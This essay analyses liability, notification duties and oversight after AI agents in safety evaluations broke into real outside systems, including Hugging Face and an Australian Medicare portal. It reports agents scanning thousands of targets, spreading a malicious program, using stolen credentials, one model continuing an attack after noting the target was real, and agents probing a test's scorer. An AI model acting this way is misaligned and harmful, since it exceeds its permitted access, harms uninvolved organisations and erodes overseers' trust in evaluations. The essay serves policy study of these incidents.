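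A short delay can be reasonable, because it can take time to work out who owns a server, and a false alarm would send the owner's staff searching for an intruder who never came. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, to send notices after identifying its incidents, which seems reasonable. OpenAI's 29 days seem too long. Kwon conceded as much, telling the inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

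Early notice also helps the victim investigate. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial AI models it tried first refused to analyse them because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own machines instead. If OpenAI had known sooner, it could have given Hugging Face its own record of what the agents did.

How far the duty to notify extends is less obvious. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In another case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before entering one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the three organisations and the public registry that had carried the program were notified, but doesn't mention any notice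 to the owners of the other 14 systems. A sensible rule would require testers to notify everyone whose machine ran their code or had data taken from it. Owners of systems that were only scanned could do little with a notice, since strangers constantly scan every public server.

### The developer, the contractor and the person who set up the test

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Its instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and, unlike the Iowa testers' badly drafted scope, set no limits on where they could look for the target. Anthropic now thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

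Irregular controlled the test environment and was the only party that could see the same fault affecting several clients, so it had a duty to warn the other clients at once and to trace every outsider their tests had reached. It would not say whether more clients were affected when asked, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Its own account of 14 August gave no total either. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called that account heavy on "marketing spin", according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, but it could have published a number without naming anyone.

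The engineer who set up the test is usually the wrong person to blame, even if the easiest. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of these cases by looking through old test records, and engineers would have a strong reason not to look if an honest mistake could end their careers. Personal liability makes more sense for someone who sees that a test has reached an outside organisation and hides it, as Joe Sullivan hid the theft at Uber.

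The developer should answer to the outside organisation for everything that happened. It decided to run the model without its usual safeguards, picked Irregular as the contractor and wanted the results. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. An organisation that finds a stranger's program on its server can't be expected to work out who configured which machine, but the developer can write a contract that makes Irregular pay its share. Anthropic comes close to this view when it says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though this doesn't admit legal liability. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports that the American publication Effort blames Anthropic and Irregular together for the incidents.

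Some of the victims had weak security, and Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, which is good advice but doesn't make the entry any more acceptable. The German courts ruled against the programmer in the Modern Solution case because weak protection still counts as protection, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little claim to more leniency than he got.

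### Laws that look for a guilty mind

Computer-crime laws generally punish a person who means to enter a system or knows that the entry is unauthorised, and an AI agent can't stand trial. The people who started these tests meant the agents to attack simulated targets or, in the Medicare case, to research public spending on medicine.

The hardest case for these laws is four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched a fictional one. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued the attack. If a human employee had written the same thing, a prosecutor could have used it to prove knowledge, and a court might have attributed that knowledge to the employer. No one at Anthropic had read the model's reasoning at the time. Laws that base liability on what people knew therefore give companies an incentive not to monitor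 their models.

HeadTopics writes that the OpenAI agent broke no current Australian law. That may be right, but no court has considered it. The Australian Federal Police gave a different reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face did report one, before anyone knew the intruder came from another company's test.

Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such harm, similar to Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the entry, and the company would normally escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded". The weakness of the offence is that it depends on luck. If two companies run equally careless tests, only the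 one whose agent happens to find a way in commits a crime, whereas a regulator that inspects the precautions would treat both alike.

### Claims for damages

A victim can sue without proving a crime. In a negligence claim, it would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused it a loss. Hugging Face would have useful evidence on the standard of care. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and has accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face also suffered a loss, because it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. But courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and lawyers would argue over whether this loss was purely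 financial.

A lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also possible in the United States, but it raises the problem of intent again. A closer fit may be the old rule that people who use explosives must pay for damage to their neighbours, however careful they were. Extending that rule to hacking tests would be a new step for a court, but the victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records it can't see.

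Damages would be a poor remedy for Medicare because its financial loss is probably small compared with the public alarm. The agent took aggregate statistics and internal files, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the government believes no personal data was involved. The US Federal Trade Commission also has an inquiry into AI developers. Its case against Uber was largely about what the company had told its customers and the commission, but an organisation that an agent enters by accident may never have been the developer's customer.

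None of these claims helps a victim who doesn't know about the break-in. Kwon agreed that the Medicare entry might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

### What a duty to notify needs

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they decide for themselves whether to notify a victim, and that they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Existing breach laws were written for intruders who would never report themselves. They mostly place the duty to notify on whoever held the data, and often only when the data is personal.

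On 10 November, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. They include compulsory reporting within a set time, which the government has not specified, and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The protection is worth having, because a company that expects punishment for every report will find reasons to doubt that an incident happened, but companies should still be liable for the victim's costs.

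If the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the entry, a developer that never checks its records never has to report. In the Medicare case, discovery took nearly twice as long as the delay that followed it. The law should also require developers to monitor agents while they run and to keep the records. OpenAI says it now does this, with an alarm for when a model uses the internet in an unintended way, and credits the system for its 48-hour warning to New South Wales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is also rechecking tests back to November 2025.

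The notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. One message to the victim's security team and another to a national cybersecurity agency would have prevented most of the nine-day delay in Australia.

### Were these just misconfigured tests?

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and Meta also cites a misconfiguration. If they are right, the remedy is to check the connections and continue testing. Effort's investigation lends some support to their explanation, because the attacks reportedly stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems.

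The explanation fits the Irregular cases best, but even there it is incomplete, since Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. It does not fit Hugging Face, where nobody had given the agents open internet access by mistake. It is also unclear whether the developers have solved the problem. The New South Wales entry appears to have happened after OpenAI tightened its controls in the summer, so the new alarm shortened the delay but did not prevent the entry. The UK AI Security Institute, testing agents from OpenAI and Anthropic separately, counted 19 unauthorised actions online in 122 runs.

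Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The two sets of tests measured different things, so their rates aren't comparable. Even at Anthropic's rate, a developer that runs 100,000 tests should expect a few accidents. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, which suggests that the danger lies in particular test designs and that someone could look for it in advance.

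### Approval from outside

Critics want hazardous tests of AI agents to require outside approval, as research on people does. A university researcher who wants to try a drug or run a psychological experiment must first get approval from an ethics committee, which weighs the risks and checks how participants will consent. Critics argue that the developer gains from the test while strangers bear part of the risk, so the developer should not be the only one to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

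The comparison is imperfect because ethics committees mainly protect participants, who can be asked for consent, whereas testers cannot ask every organisation an agent might enter. Biosafety committees are a better model because they review laboratory work that could harm people nearby if something escaped. In the United States, committees that oversee federally funded genetic engineering must include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. For AI tests, the equivalent community would be the companies and public bodies that run services on the internet.

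Developers can fairly object that these tests are safety work. They have to know what a model can do before releasing it, and a committee that takes three months might lead them to test less. Approving each test design once, rather than each run, would remove much of the delay. A harder objection to answer is that a committee would have approved the test anyway, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the models had no internet access and would have said so on the application. Outside approval is therefore worth having only if somebody independent checks whether the models can reach the internet before the test begins.

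The rule would also have to cover more than hacking exercises. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not taking part in one, so a committee that reviewed only those exercises would have missed it. Like the other agents, it lacked the usual safeguards and had access to the internet, and it would be better to require review for any test that combines those two conditions.

So far, outsiders have mostly been brought in after an incident. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report found that, contrary to a common belief, the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. But the warning signs that OpenAI missed came weeks before the attack, mostly outside the review period.

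Australia's planned regulator would oversee security controls during development, evaluate models independently and impose penalties. It will struggle to police every test that affects Australia, because an agent tested in one country can enter a server in another. Australia could require such controls of any company selling AI services there. That would give large developers a reason to comply, but a small contractor with no Australian customers could ignore the requirement.
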